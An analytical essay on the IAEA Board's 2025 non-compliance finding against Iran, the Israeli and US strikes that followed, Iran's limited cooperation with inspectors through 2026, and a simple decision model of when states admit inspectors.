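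Before the vote, the Arms Control Association agreed that Iran must answer for its violations but advised against a resolution while the talks continued. It expected Iran to respond by enriching more or cooperating less, and warned that such an exchange could end the negotiations and "increase the risk of conflict". Iran's response to the Board's previous resolution, on 21 November 2024, was good evidence for the first part of this forecast. Within two weeks, Iran changed how it fed its centrifuges at Fordow, which raised the plant's output of 60 per cent enriched uranium to more than 34 kilograms a month. Before the June vote, Iran warned that it might respond in the same way, and Iran International quoted its boast that last time "we increased 60 percent enrichment sevenfold".

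Within hours of the June resolution, Iran's Foreign Ministry and atomic energy organisation announced that Iran would open a new enrichment site and install more advanced centrifuges at Fordow. Iran had already declared the Fordow plan to the Agency, and inspectors had verified on 28 May that the work had not begun. The new site was more worrying, because Iran had stopped applying modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. Under the older rule, which Iran claimed to follow, inspectors might learn the details only about six months before any uranium arrived.

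### How Israel and the United States justified the strikes

Israel attacked Iran early on 13 June. By its own count, it hit eight nuclear-related facilities and more than 720 military sites over twelve days, and killed about 30 commanders and 11 nuclear scientists. Iran fired more than 550 missiles in reply. On 22 June the United States dropped bunker-busting bombs on Fordow and Natanz, and hit Isfahan with missiles from a submarine. A ceasefire took effect two days later. Galbraith cites an estimate that more than 1,000 people were killed in Iran, including over 400 civilians. Israel counted 31 people killed on its side.

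Danon (2025), in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, sent the Security Council a letter from Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar. It first claims that "reliable intelligence" had confirmed a sharp acceleration in Iran's secret work on nuclear weapons. It then accuses Iran of deceiving the world and obstructing safeguards, and cites the Board:

> As recently determined by the IAEA Board of Governors, Iran is in non-compliance

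Sa'ar added that Iran had responded by "expanding its enrichment", presumably referring to the announcements of 12 June. Much more of the letter is about Iran's missiles, its attacks in 2024, its armed allies and its leaders' threats to destroy Israel. The finding, which Sa'ar quoted accurately, supported his claim that Iran had broken the rules and misled inspectors. But his claim that Iran was close to a bomb depended on Israeli intelligence that other governments could not check.

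Later Israeli statements gave the finding more emphasis. *Operation "Rising Lion" and the Iranian nuclear program and ballistic missiles threat* (2025), a September working paper by Israel's Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Geneva, cites the finding under the wrong document number and quotes the Board's statement that the Agency could not rule out diversion. In the legal magazine JUSTICE, Israel's ambassador in Geneva, Daniel Meron, introduced the same quotation by writing that Israel "was not alone in its assessment" of a nuclear-armed Iran. But the Board had assessed only what inspectors could verify. Meron treated the inspectors' uncertainty as agreement with Israel's conclusion, much as Blair and Powell had treated Iraq's missing records as evidence of weapons.

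The working paper also lists some of Israel's targets. None of the four places in Grossi's report is among them, and Iran had left little there to bomb. Israel bombed declared plants at Natanz, Isfahan, Fordow and Arak, as well as laboratories and offices that it connected with weapons research. Much of the bombing fell on sites Iran had declared, although the Board had censured it for concealment. The Agency's report on enrichment, which became public on 11 June, gave the number of centrifuges running in each hall at Natanz and Fordow in the last days of May. Israel probably knew this already, but any state reading the report could see how much its own declarations might reveal to an enemy.

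On 27 June the United States Mission to the United Nations (2025) informed the Security Council by letter that the United States had acted in "collective self-defense" of Israel and to protect its own interests. The letter cites more than forty years of Iranian hostility, Iran's attacks on Israel and its refusal to stop enriching uranium beyond civilian needs. It does not mention the IAEA, the Board or the finding of non-compliance, although the United States had sponsored the resolution two weeks earlier. The omission may have been an oversight, or the drafters may have thought the resolution inconvenient. They claimed that "peaceful measures were exhausted", but the Board had just given Iran more time and endorsed the talks.

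Iran used the inspectors' work in its own defence. *Letter dated 30 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative* (Permanent Mission of Iran to the United Nations, 2025) claims that Grossi's report had confirmed there was no evidence of a weapons programme, which is stronger than the report's "no credible indications" of a structured one. The letter also claims that the report did not substantiate any breach of safeguards, which is wrong because Grossi had concluded that Iran failed to declare nuclear material at three places.

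### How close Iran was to a bomb

Israel's legal right to act in self-defence depended largely on how imminent an Iranian attack was, and lawyers had little public evidence on which to judge this. According to Galbraith, American intelligence agencies estimated at the start of 2025 that Iran could enrich its uranium stock to weapons grade within days but would need at least a year to fit it into a missile warhead. They also judged that Iran had not made a final decision to build a weapon. Some Iranian scientists were exploring a cruder bomb that they could finish sooner, though it would not work well on a missile.

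In its working paper, Israel claimed that newer intelligence showed Iran had sped up research on neutron sources, on systems for setting off explosives at many points at once, and on computer models of nuclear explosions. If that was true, Iran had resumed the kind of work that Grossi described at Lavisan-Shian and Marivan. But Israel published its conclusions without the evidence behind them, so neither lawyers nor inspectors could test them.

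Israel could have drawn a better argument from the inspectors' reports than the one it drew from the finding. Iran had a large stock of 60 per cent uranium. The Agency no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had built, and Iran was refusing to give early notice of new plants and had just announced another. Israel could reasonably fear that Iran would finish the enrichment at an unmonitored site and that Israel would find out too late. This is a strong argument for wanting inspectors back with full access, but a weaker one for attacking on 13 June, because most of these gaps had existed since 2021 and none showed that Iran had decided to build a bomb, let alone use one.

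Meron argued that anyone judging the strikes had to consider Iran's breach of its obligations, its work on weapons and its threats against Israel together. In its letter, Iran took the strictest view, that self-defence must wait for an attack, and cited rulings of the International Court of Justice. It also denied ever having attacked Israel, which is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of missiles it fired at Israel in April and October 2024, after Israel killed Iranian officials or allies.

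### Whether the finding caused the attack

Israel had prepared the attack long before the Board voted. Galbraith describes it as apparently "long in the making" and delayed because of the American negotiations and in the hope of American support. Galbraith cites a New York Times article of 16 April, which reported that Trump had waved off an Israeli strike after his advisers disagreed about it. The article appeared eight weeks before the resolution and six weeks before Grossi's report. Israel also could not have organised a campaign against hundreds of targets in the hours between the vote and the first bombs.

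The United States was also pulling staff out of the Middle East by the time the Board voted, and Trump was warning that the region could become dangerous, according to a Reuters report carried by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. The withdrawal began before there was a finding, whereas in 1998 American staff left Iraq on the night the Security Council received Butler's report.

The vote could still have affected the choice of day. The result was easy to predict. By 6 June the four sponsors were known to be planning a resolution for the meeting that opened on the 9th. The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025) recorded that diplomats had expected Grossi's report to lead to action against Iran. Israel could therefore have set a date just after the vote so that it could cite the finding. But there were other reasons to attack that week. The talks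 were going badly, and Israel may have wanted to strike before the round on 15 June, because a compromise there would have made an attack harder to defend. Iran accused it of this. In its letter, Israel attributed the timing to "a critical development" in Iran's weapons programme, not to the vote.

In November 1998 Clinton and Blair had in effect promised not to bomb Iraq if UNSCOM reported full cooperation. Nobody made Iran a comparable offer about the Board's vote. The resolution set no deadline and threatened no force, and Israel had opposed even the 2015 deal, under which Iran accepted strict limits and close inspection. If the Board had rejected the resolution, Israel would still have had its intelligence, its plans and Grossi's figures on enriched uranium, and would probably have had to drop only one sentence from its letter to the Security Council. On this evidence the finding was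 a ground for the attack but very probably did not cause it, though it may have affected the exact date.

The Board may have influenced the attack earlier and less directly, through its resolution censuring Iran in November 2024. Iran responded by raising its output of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and the growing stockpile became one of Israel's main arguments for attacking. The Board was right to object to Iran's conduct, and Iran was responsible for its response, but the censure led Iran to make more of the material that alarmed Israel and did not get inspectors the answers they wanted.

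It is also uncertain whether the finding gave the attackers diplomatic cover. At the Security Council's emergency meeting on 22 June, only Israel clearly supported the American strikes. Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone questioned or denied their legality, while some other members stressed their opposition to Iran acquiring a nuclear weapon. Russia and China had voted against the finding ten days earlier, so it was unlikely to persuade them.

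The contrast with 1981 suggests the finding may have mattered more to Western governments. When the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing Osirak, it noted that Iraq had accepted IAEA safeguards and that the Agency had testified that they were satisfactorily applied. Iran could not claim such a record in 2025, and Britain and France, both permanent members of the Council, had just backed the Board's finding that it was in breach of its safeguards obligations. But the United States had also bombed Iran and could veto any condemnation, so the Council could not have repeated its 1981 resolution whatever the Board had found.

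### The quarrel over the "final pretext"

While the war was still going on, Grossi said the Agency had no hard evidence that Iran was actively developing nuclear weapons. Iran's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, replied on X: "This is too late." In the message, reported by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, he accused Grossi of having obscured this truth in a biased report. He said the United States and the three European governments had used the report to draft the resolution, which Israel then used "as a final pretext" for war, and that Grossi had made the Agency "a partner to this unjust war of aggression".

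Grossi told CNN that his report could hardly be a basis for military action. He was right about its contents, since it did not describe an imminent attack, and the Board had ordered him to write it. But this only partly answers Baghaei, who was complaining about what other governments had done with the report. Israel had plainly used the Board's finding in its public case.

Baghaei's accusation that Grossi hid the truth is unfounded. Grossi included the assessment that there were no credible indications of a current weapons programme, and Iran's own mission quoted it on 3 June, ten days before the attack. Baghaei had a better case against the resolution's four sponsors, who left the assessment out. He could also fairly ask why Grossi stated it more prominently only after the bombing began, when Netanyahu's office had been claiming since 31 May that Iran was determined to complete a weapons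 programme. But if Grossi had publicly corrected one government's reading of a report, he would have risked looking partisan to the others, and Iran had done little to earn his help. It had given inspectors explanations they found inaccurate, removed their cameras and barred some of the most experienced among them.

Iran had warned in its note of 3 June that it would take "appropriate decisions" if the Western states persisted. The IAEA later recorded that a new Iranian law suspending cooperation with the Agency came into force on 2 July.

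## Iran's cooperation with inspectors since the strikes

With Iran's agreement, the IAEA stopped work in the country when the bombing began on 13 June 2025, and by the end of the month it had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. On 13 June Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". The IAEA later reported that Grossi had replied that Iran must declare any nuclear material it moved. Iran has still not told the Agency whether it moved any.

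### The suspension law and the Cairo understanding

Iran's parliament passed the suspension law with the votes of 221 of the 223 members present, according to JURIST's *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency*. President Masoud Pezeshkian signed it on 2 July. *Iran orders suspension of cooperation with UN nuclear agency* (Stockdale, 2025) reported that the main condition for lifting the suspension was a guarantee of security for Iran's nuclear facilities and scientists. JURIST adds that Iran also wanted to keep its right to enrich uranium, a demand largely unrelated to safety. The Supreme National Security Council, Iran's highest security body, would decide when the conditions had been met. Since the law gave no timetable, the Council could choose to open one site and close another.

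Grossi insisted that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, but he was willing to negotiate how inspections would resume. On 14 August Iran sent him a draft arrangement under which the Agency would have to request inspections of undamaged sites case by case. Iran would submit a report on the bombed sites within a month of a final agreement, and the two sides would discuss access to them only after that.

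Grossi and Araghchi signed a different text in Cairo on 9 September. According to the IAEA's summary, the Agency would keep giving advance notice of inspections at undamaged sites, and Iran would report on the bombed sites and their nuclear material "at the earliest possible time". Grossi had avoided the case-by-case requests, but the text also dropped the one-month limit in Iran's own draft. World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation* quotes him as saying that Iran would follow its "recently adopted internal procedures". The Supreme National Security Council would therefore still decide on access, and the two sides had not settled whether Iran's new law or its safeguards agreement took precedence.

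Over the next two days the Agency gave notice of inspections at four undamaged facilities in Tehran and seven more at Isfahan. Iran let inspectors into one of them, the Tehran research reactor. On 28 September the UN sanctions on Iran came back into force, because Britain, France and Germany had used a clause in the 2015 deal to restore them. Iran then stopped applying the Cairo understanding, according to Dutch Caribbean News' *IAEA passes resolution demanding nuclear access from Iran; Tehran rejects*, but did not formally notify the Agency.

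### A return to undamaged sites only

Inspections nevertheless continued. They had restarted on 27 August at Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power station, and by 12 November 2025 inspectors had visited seven of the 13 facilities that the Agency considered undamaged. Iran counted 11 inspections since the end of August. The IAEA gave no total but listed at least 15, perhaps because it counted each reactor unit at Bushehr separately. Davenport (2025) wrote in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that the Agency had reported no Iranian steps to implement the Cairo understanding, but the Agency had reported that Iran had "begun to facilitate" access to undamaged sites. Inspectors had not visited any of the eight damaged sites.

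On 20 November the Board voted 19 to three, with 12 abstentions, to adopt a resolution proposed by the United States, Britain, France and Germany. The resolution demanded full compliance and asked Grossi for quarterly reports. Britain's ambassador, Corinne Kitsell, argued that the text "requests no more than what Iran is already legally obligated to provide", Davenport reports. The same day, Iran wrote to Grossi that the Cairo understanding was "no longer valid", and Araghchi blamed the resolution for disrupting cooperation.

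The cancellation had a limited effect on inspections because Iran had barely been applying the arrangement. Six undamaged facilities remained, and by late January 2026 Iran had opened four of them. In mid-February it also let inspectors into a nuclear waste store at Karaj and a small location in Tehran. The IAEA reported that, by 27 February, inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power station in the early stages of construction that held no nuclear material. Iran was choosing which requests to grant, much as it had proposed in August.

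Iran still refused to let anyone see the bombed sites or to submit the report on them. In a letter of 2 February it called the normal implementation of safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" after the attacks and under continuing threats. It said it would cooperate further if the threats ended. Grossi replied the next day that Iran's cooperation could not depend on the elimination of "perceived threats". Iran was attacked again at the end of that month.

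### War, a referral and the November standoff

Grossi attended indirect talks between Iran and the United States in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026 to advise on verification. Technical discussions were due in Vienna in the week of 2 March. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. As in June 2025, the attack came a few days before scheduled talks. Grossi had sent the Board his quarterly report the day before, but the report can hardly have caused the attack, because an operation of this kind takes much longer than a day to prepare.

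The IAEA stopped inspecting for the second time in nine months. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Grossi's report of 4 June, lists the attacks on nuclear sites that followed. Satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran reported attacks on the Bushehr site on four dates between 4 March and 27 April, and the IAEA saw that a structure about 350 metres from the reactor had been damaged. The heavy water plant at Khondab was severely damaged in late March.

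From 1 to 3 June Iran let inspectors back into Bushehr. They could not visit the other undamaged facilities, most of which they had seen only months earlier. On 10 June the Board passed another resolution, by 21 votes to three with ten abstentions. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board stressed that Iran's agreement "cannot be unilaterally amended or suspended" and warned that it stood ready to decide when to report Iran to the Security Council.

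A settlement seemed close in mid-June, when the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum of broad principles for ending the war. On 24 June Grossi announced that inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026), but the bombed sites stayed closed to inspectors. In September US forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers within a week, and Iran struck American targets in Jordan.

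On 9 September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to three, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight abstentions. It was the first such report on Iran in 20 years, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*. The Board asked Grossi to send the Council the new resolution, two earlier ones and his latest report, and backed a diplomatic settlement, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The resolution's sponsors recalled in a statement published by the UK government (2026) that the Board had put off reporting Iran in June and September 2025 and had passed up another chance that November.

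The referral changed little. The old UN sanctions had already returned a year earlier, and Russia and China could veto new ones. Grossi told the Board in November that in the quarter after the referral inspectors had gone only to Bushehr, as in June. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that on 19 November the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". They also cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from reaching the bombed sites.

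Ten days later Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, added a condition, arguing that the Agency could not demand inspections of the bombed sites while it refused to condemn the attacks on them. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* reports that Eslami also said Iran had no objection to readmitting inspectors everywhere, as before the war, and that he called the suspension a wartime security measure.

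### What the inspectors no longer know

When the bombing began, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, out of almost ten tonnes of enriched uranium in all. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of the 60 per cent material and estimated the rest from the plants' past operating records. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Grossi has warned the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them.

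The Agency aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, because a state could quickly turn it into a weapon. By November 2026, its inspectors had not seen Iran's stock for 17 months. The Western governments said that month that the Agency had lacked continuity of knowledge for a year and a half. Grossi had already told the Board in June that it had been lost (IAEA, 2026).

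Continuity is difficult to restore because inspectors confirm this month's stock using last month's figure and a record of what has come in and gone out since. If Iran opened the bombed plants, they would have to search the rubble, measure whatever uranium Iran showed them and compare it with the figures for 13 June 2025. If some were missing, they would have to work out whether the bombing had scattered or buried it, or Iran had hidden it. Iraq's unexplained chemical bombs posed a similar problem for Blix, though his inspectors had more than a decade of Iraqi paperwork to check.

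The Agency knows even less about the new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran notified it of the plant on 12 June 2025, the day the Board found Iran in non-compliance. The Agency asked to visit at once and Iran agreed. Davenport says the visit was planned for 13 June, the day the strikes began, and the Agency cancelled it. No inspector has been there since. The Agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Davenport thinks some of Iran's surviving centrifuges could be inside.

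In this case the attack prevented an inspection visit that Iran had already accepted. But Iran has had many chances since then to reschedule it. In February 2026 Iran wrote that the plant had been "subjected to illegal military attacks". The IAEA could not check this claim, so it offered to examine the design documents at an office in Tehran instead. It recorded no Iranian acceptance of the offer before the war resumed ten days later.

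### Iran's reasons, and the evidence for them

Physical danger is the best-supported reason for inspectors' limited access. The Agency itself withdrew its inspectors in June 2025 and stopped work again in February 2026, and the attacks at Bushehr came close to the reactor. On 9 September 2026, Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, told the Board that airstrikes had made safe access "materially impossible". American and Iranian forces were exchanging fire that week.

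But danger does not explain which sites Iran opened. In June 2026, while the war was still going on, inspectors worked for three days at Bushehr, where Iran had reported attacks as recently as 27 April, but they could not enter the research laboratories in Tehran. Danger also does not explain why Iran refused them access to the bombed plants between late August 2025 and February 2026, when they were travelling to Tehran and Isfahan for other visits. Iran could also have written its overdue report on the bombed plants without admitting any inspectors.

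The claim that inspections help an enemy choose targets fits this pattern much better. The United States and Israel would learn little new from a visit to an undamaged research reactor, but a visit to Fordow or Natanz would show them what had survived, and the overdue report would show them where the uranium was. According to Savage Minds, Iran has argued that anyone who presses for inspections during the war is trying to gather intelligence for further attacks. *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), a Jewish Press editorial very hostile to Iran, reports that Iran's mission in Vienna repeated on 18 November that attackers could use what inspectors learn.

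The Board's resolution of November 2025 offers some support for this fear. In it, the Board asked Grossi to report "the locations, quantities, chemical forms, and enrichment levels" of Iran's uranium, along with its stocks of centrifuges. The request came from four governments, one of which had bombed Iran five months earlier, and the reports were also to go to the Security Council. In February 2026 Grossi had no new figures, but he wrote that satellite pictures showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan, and that uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent had been stored inside. Anyone could buy the pictures, but the inspectors' records of the stored uranium helped to explain why the traffic mattered.

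None of this proves that the inspectors helped the attackers. The Agency had reported the size of Iran's stock every quarter for years, and Israel and the United States have their own satellites and spies. Iran has also made the much more serious accusation that Grossi passed sensitive information about its facilities to both countries. The best-documented incident is the mistaken removal of the Fordow pages in May 2025, for which Iran barred the two inspectors responsible. Iran has better grounds for worrying about what the Agency must tell its member governments than for accusing its staff of spying.

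Iran's law also demanded security for its scientists. JURIST reports that Israel had apparently killed at least 14 of them, while Israel counted 11. The scientists were plainly in danger, but it is much less clear that inspections exposed them. Inspectors do meet the people who run nuclear plants, but Israel had other ways to learn names, including the archive its agents took from Tehran in 2018.

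Iranian officials also complain that their enemies use the Agency's findings as a pretext. The complaint has a basis, because Israel quoted the June 2025 finding to justify its strikes, although the finding very probably did not cause the attack. By September 2026 Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi was making a different argument, writing on X that the attackers had disrupted inspections and then used the disruption "as a pretext to pass a resolution". This is partly unfair to the resolution's sponsors, because the finding they referred to the Security Council concerned uranium traces and undeclared sites from long before the war. But much of the June 2026 resolution was about access that Iran had lost or withdrawn since the bombing. The Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) that Najafi told the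 Board in November that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect.

Eslami's demand for a condemnation is harder to take at face value. Grossi told the Board on the first day of the strikes that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, and in June 2026 he called an attack on any facility "unacceptable, a no-go, taboo". He spoke in general terms, while Iran wants the Agency to condemn the United States and Israel. It would be hard for him to do that because he answers to a Board on which the United States always sits and which has never condemned the strikes. A condemnation would also not make it any safer for Iran to show inspectors the plants at Fordow and Natanz. Together with Iran's other terms, the demand suggests that Iran is also withholding access as a bargaining chip. Those terms include an end to the naval blockade, war reparations and the release of frozen assets before it will discuss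 its nuclear programme.

### The Western reply and the years before the strikes

The four Western governments answer that Iran has no right to make any of these bargains. In a June 2026 statement to the Board, published by the UK government, they said that safeguards obligations "are not optional" and that Iran's cooperation fell far short of its legal duty "even considering the extenuating circumstances it faces". The safeguards agreement remains in force as long as Iran belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it does not make inspections depend on a foreign government's promise not to attack.

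Najafi has moved some way towards this position. In September 2026 he claimed that Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended its safeguards obligations" but could not perform them during a war. That is hard to reconcile with a law whose title refers to a suspension. But he does concede that the obligations still stand, so the two sides are left arguing about whether Iran can meet them. Bushehr shows that it can, at least in part.

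The Western governments also argue that Iran began stonewalling inspectors before the strikes, and they are right. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, stopped giving early notice of new plants, and barred inspectors from the workshops where it made and assembled centrifuges. It had cameras removed in June 2022.

Even so, before the strikes the Agency could count Iran's declared uranium, which it has not been able to do since. Inspectors had verified nearly all of the 60 per cent stock before June 2025, which a Jewish Press editorial overlooks when it claims that Iran's refusal to account for that stock was part of the reason for the strikes. The editorial also calls transparency "the surest protection against attack", which is not very convincing given that American bombers struck Fordow on 22 June 2025, after inspectors had been there on 14 May. A defender of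 the editorial could reply that Iran had been open only about the sites it chose to declare.

The 2021 cuts also had some connection to violence. Parliament ordered them in December 2020, days after assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist whom Israel regarded as the head of Iran's weapons work. But the law's stated aim was to get American sanctions lifted, and in 2019 Iran had already begun to abandon its commitments under the 2015 deal in response to sanctions.

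Two parts of Iran's conduct help to separate the effect of the strikes from its older habits. Since the strikes, Iran has said nothing to the Agency about the undeclared sites at the centre of the June 2025 finding. It had demolished or cleaned them up years earlier, so answering would reveal no targets, and fear of attack cannot explain the silence. At the undamaged sites, however, the attacks do seem to have reduced access. Iran opened 12 of the 13 between August 2025 and February 2026, which suggests it had little to hide there. After the second attack it closed nine of those 12 and kept only the three units at Bushehr open.

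### Calls to leave the treaty

Iranian parliamentarians began pressing for withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty within days of the referral, and Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported on 20 September 2026 that they had submitted a bill. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints and oversees the supreme leader, called a review of possible withdrawal and of Iran's military doctrine an "unavoidable necessity". Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026) attributes this to repeated threats against the country, not to the Board's votes.

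The Assembly cannot take Iran out of the treaty. The National Security Council would have to decide, and the supreme leader would have the final say. The council's head, Mohsen Rezaei, had said a week earlier that no decision had been made on changing Iran's nuclear doctrine. Iran says that under this doctrine it does not seek nuclear weapons, which the late Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei declared forbidden under Islam. On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the parliamentary committee on national security, promised that parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the state had decided, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*.

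If Iran withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its safeguards agreement would lapse and the Agency would lose the legal basis for its demands. The treaty requires three months' notice, which would give Iran's enemies time to attack before the exit took effect. Many governments would also take the notice as a decision to build a bomb. Russia, which has voted against every resolution on Iran since June 2025, does not want Iran to leave, according to the Komsomolskaya Pravda article *Законопроекты уже готовы*. Iran's foreign ministry confirmed that officials were discussing withdrawal but said that Iran remained a party to the treaty. For now, Iran can keep inspectors away from its bombed plants without leaving, but it will face further votes in Vienna.

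## What the cases show about the effect on cooperation

The IAEA's Board of Governors has made seven findings of non-compliance, not counting votes that extended an earlier finding. The first six appear in *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), which Olli Heinonen, a former head of the Agency's safeguards department, wrote for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

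| Finding | What followed within a year | Whether an attacker cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, July 1991 | The Security Council demanded full disclosure, and inspectors went on searching. | No. In 1998 and 2003 the attackers relied on later reports. |
| Romania, June 1992 | The Board's chair noted the breach without a resolution. Ordinary inspections continued. | No attack |
| North Korea, April 1993 | The Security Council urged compliance. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty but restricted inspectors. | No attack. The United States considered one in 1994. |
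| Libya, March 2004 | The Security Council welcomed Libya's disarmament, and inspections went ahead. | No. The bombing of 2011 had other grounds. |
| Iran, September 2005 | The Board reported Iran to the Security Council. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. | No attack |
| Syria, June 2011 | The Security Council did nothing. Syria offered conditional access to one site. | No. Israel had bombed that site in 2007. |
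| Iran, June 2025 | Israel attacked the next day and the United States ten days after the vote. Iran suspended cooperation, then partly resumed it. Both attacked again in February 2026. | Yes, Israel in June 2025 |

In one of the seven cases, an attacker struck within a year and cited the finding. If the cases were independent and each had the same chance of attack, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for that chance would run from under 1 per cent to about 58 per cent. The record is therefore compatible with findings leading to attacks almost never or more than half the time. The cases are also not independent, since two concern Iran.

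The proportion also depends on what counts as a finding. The Board declared North Korea in further non-compliance in June 1994 and February 2003. It avoided the term "non-compliance" for South Korea and Egypt, though *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* argues that both were effectively cases of it. Adding these four makes the proportion one in eleven, and dropping Romania's minor breach from the original seven makes it one in six.

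A government with powerful enemies and a suspicious programme is more likely both to receive a finding and to be bombed, whether or not one leads to the other. A fair test would compare such a state with similar states that received no finding. Israel bombed two states without a finding, Iraq in 1981 (the Osirak reactor) and Syria in 2007.

In Syria, Israel destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in September 2007, before inspectors had made any finding about it. They reached the site only in June 2008 and found particles of processed uranium. According to Carnegie Endowment (2011), the Agency's Director General, Yukiya Amano, looked for public evidence to corroborate American intelligence before he agreed with Washington that the building had been a reactor.

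How each breach came to light may matter more than the number of attacks. According to UNIDIR, Romania, Libya and South Korea reported themselves, the Agency's normal procedures exposed North Korea and Egypt, and information from outside the Agency led to the cases against Iraq, Iran and Syria. Of these eight, other states have bombed only the last three over weapons programmes. Nobody has bombed a state over something it admitted or inspectors found themselves. With eight states this could be chance, but it suggests that attackers mostly act on what they already believe.

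The two findings against Iran allow a rough comparison. Iran cut its cooperation after both, but only the second was followed by an attack. Inspectors would probably have lost some access in 2025 even without the attack, since Iran announced a new enrichment site within hours of the vote on the second finding.

### When admitting inspectors pays

A government choosing whether to admit inspectors faces some risk of attack either way. Call the chance of attack a1 if it admits them and a0 if it refuses. L1 and L0 are the losses it would suffer from an attack in each case, and V is the benefit of admission, such as trade or an end to sanctions. Admitting is worth V − (a1 × L1) and refusing is worth −(a0 × L0). Admitting is therefore better if

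V > (a1 × L1) − (a0 × L0)

Suppose Borland, the imaginary country with the hidden barrels, would gain $3 billion from admitting inspectors. An attack would cost it $40 billion if it had kept them out and $50 billion if it had let them in, because the attacker could aim its bombs better. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

| What Borland believes | a1 × L1 | a0 × L0 | Difference | Choice when V = 3 |
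|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal is more dangerous (a1 = 5%, a0 = 10%) | 2.5 | 4 | −1.5 | Admit |
| Admission has become more dangerous (a1 = 15%, a0 = 10%) | 7.5 | 4 | 3.5 | Refuse |
| Both are equally dangerous (a1 = 15%, a0 = 15%) | 7.5 | 6 | 1.5 | Admit |

In the second row, Borland has seen an attacker quote an inspection report while bombing a neighbour. It now thinks admitting inspectors is three times as dangerous as it did in the first row, so it refuses them. In the third row, it sees the same danger in admission but also believes that an enemy this aggressive would attack a state that kept inspectors out, so it admits them. Even a 40 per cent risk of attack with inspectors would be worth taking if the risk without them were 50 per cent, because the expected losses would be equal and Borland would still gain its $3 billion. The decision depends on the difference between the two risks,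 each weighted by its loss.

Syria's choice in 2013 fits this easily, since the American threat made refusing inspectors more dangerous and the offer to hold back made admitting them less risky. Iran's choice after February 2026 fits too. It had opened nearly all its undamaged sites and was bombed anyway, so it had little reason to think admission made an attack less likely, and there was no sign of sanctions relief.

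The chance a1 depends on whether a state has something to hide. Suppose an enemy attacks with a probability of 20 per cent after an adverse finding and 2 per cent after a clean report. If Borland is honest and puts the chance of an adverse finding at 10 per cent, a1 is 3.8 per cent, and it should admit inspectors. If it is hiding a bomb programme and puts that chance at 80 per cent, a1 is 16.4 per cent, and it should refuse. When refusal costs $4 billion, as in the first row, an honest Borland would refuse only if it put the chance of an adverse finding at about two in three or higher.

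If inspection findings can lead to attacks, this mainly deters guilty states from admitting inspectors, provided that inspectors can tell who is guilty. Iraq could not clear itself in 2003 because it had destroyed its weapons without keeping records, so its position was close to that of a guilty state. A state also has no advantage in being honest if its enemy would attack as readily after a clean report as after a bad one.

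Governments do not have these numbers, and their guesses about an enemy's intentions can be badly wrong. The formula is still useful for testing claims. Anyone who argues that the attack on Iran will keep other states from admitting inspectors has to show that the attack raised a1 × L1 by more than it raised a0 × L0.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

L1 may exceed L0 because inspectors learn things that help an attacker. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman made this the centre of a general theory in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). They wanted to explain why rivals rarely agree to limit arms and check on each other, even though they could save the money that arms races waste.

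In their model, state A offers state B a share of something they dispute, in one period after another. B can arm secretly at a cost k, and each attempt succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ, which is higher when B admits monitors. B keeps an agreement not to arm if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the largest reward that A can offer B for complying and withdraw if B cheats, G is what B would gain by getting the weapon, and δ is the weight that both states give to the next period. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance that cheating comes to light, either because the weapon now exists or because A caught the attempt. The right side is the temptation to cheat. With invented values of 10 for S, 40 for G and 1 for k, and ignoring δ, B stays honest if τ is at least 22 per cent when λ is 10 per cent. If B can arm faster and λ is 20 per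 cent, τ must be at least 63 per cent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

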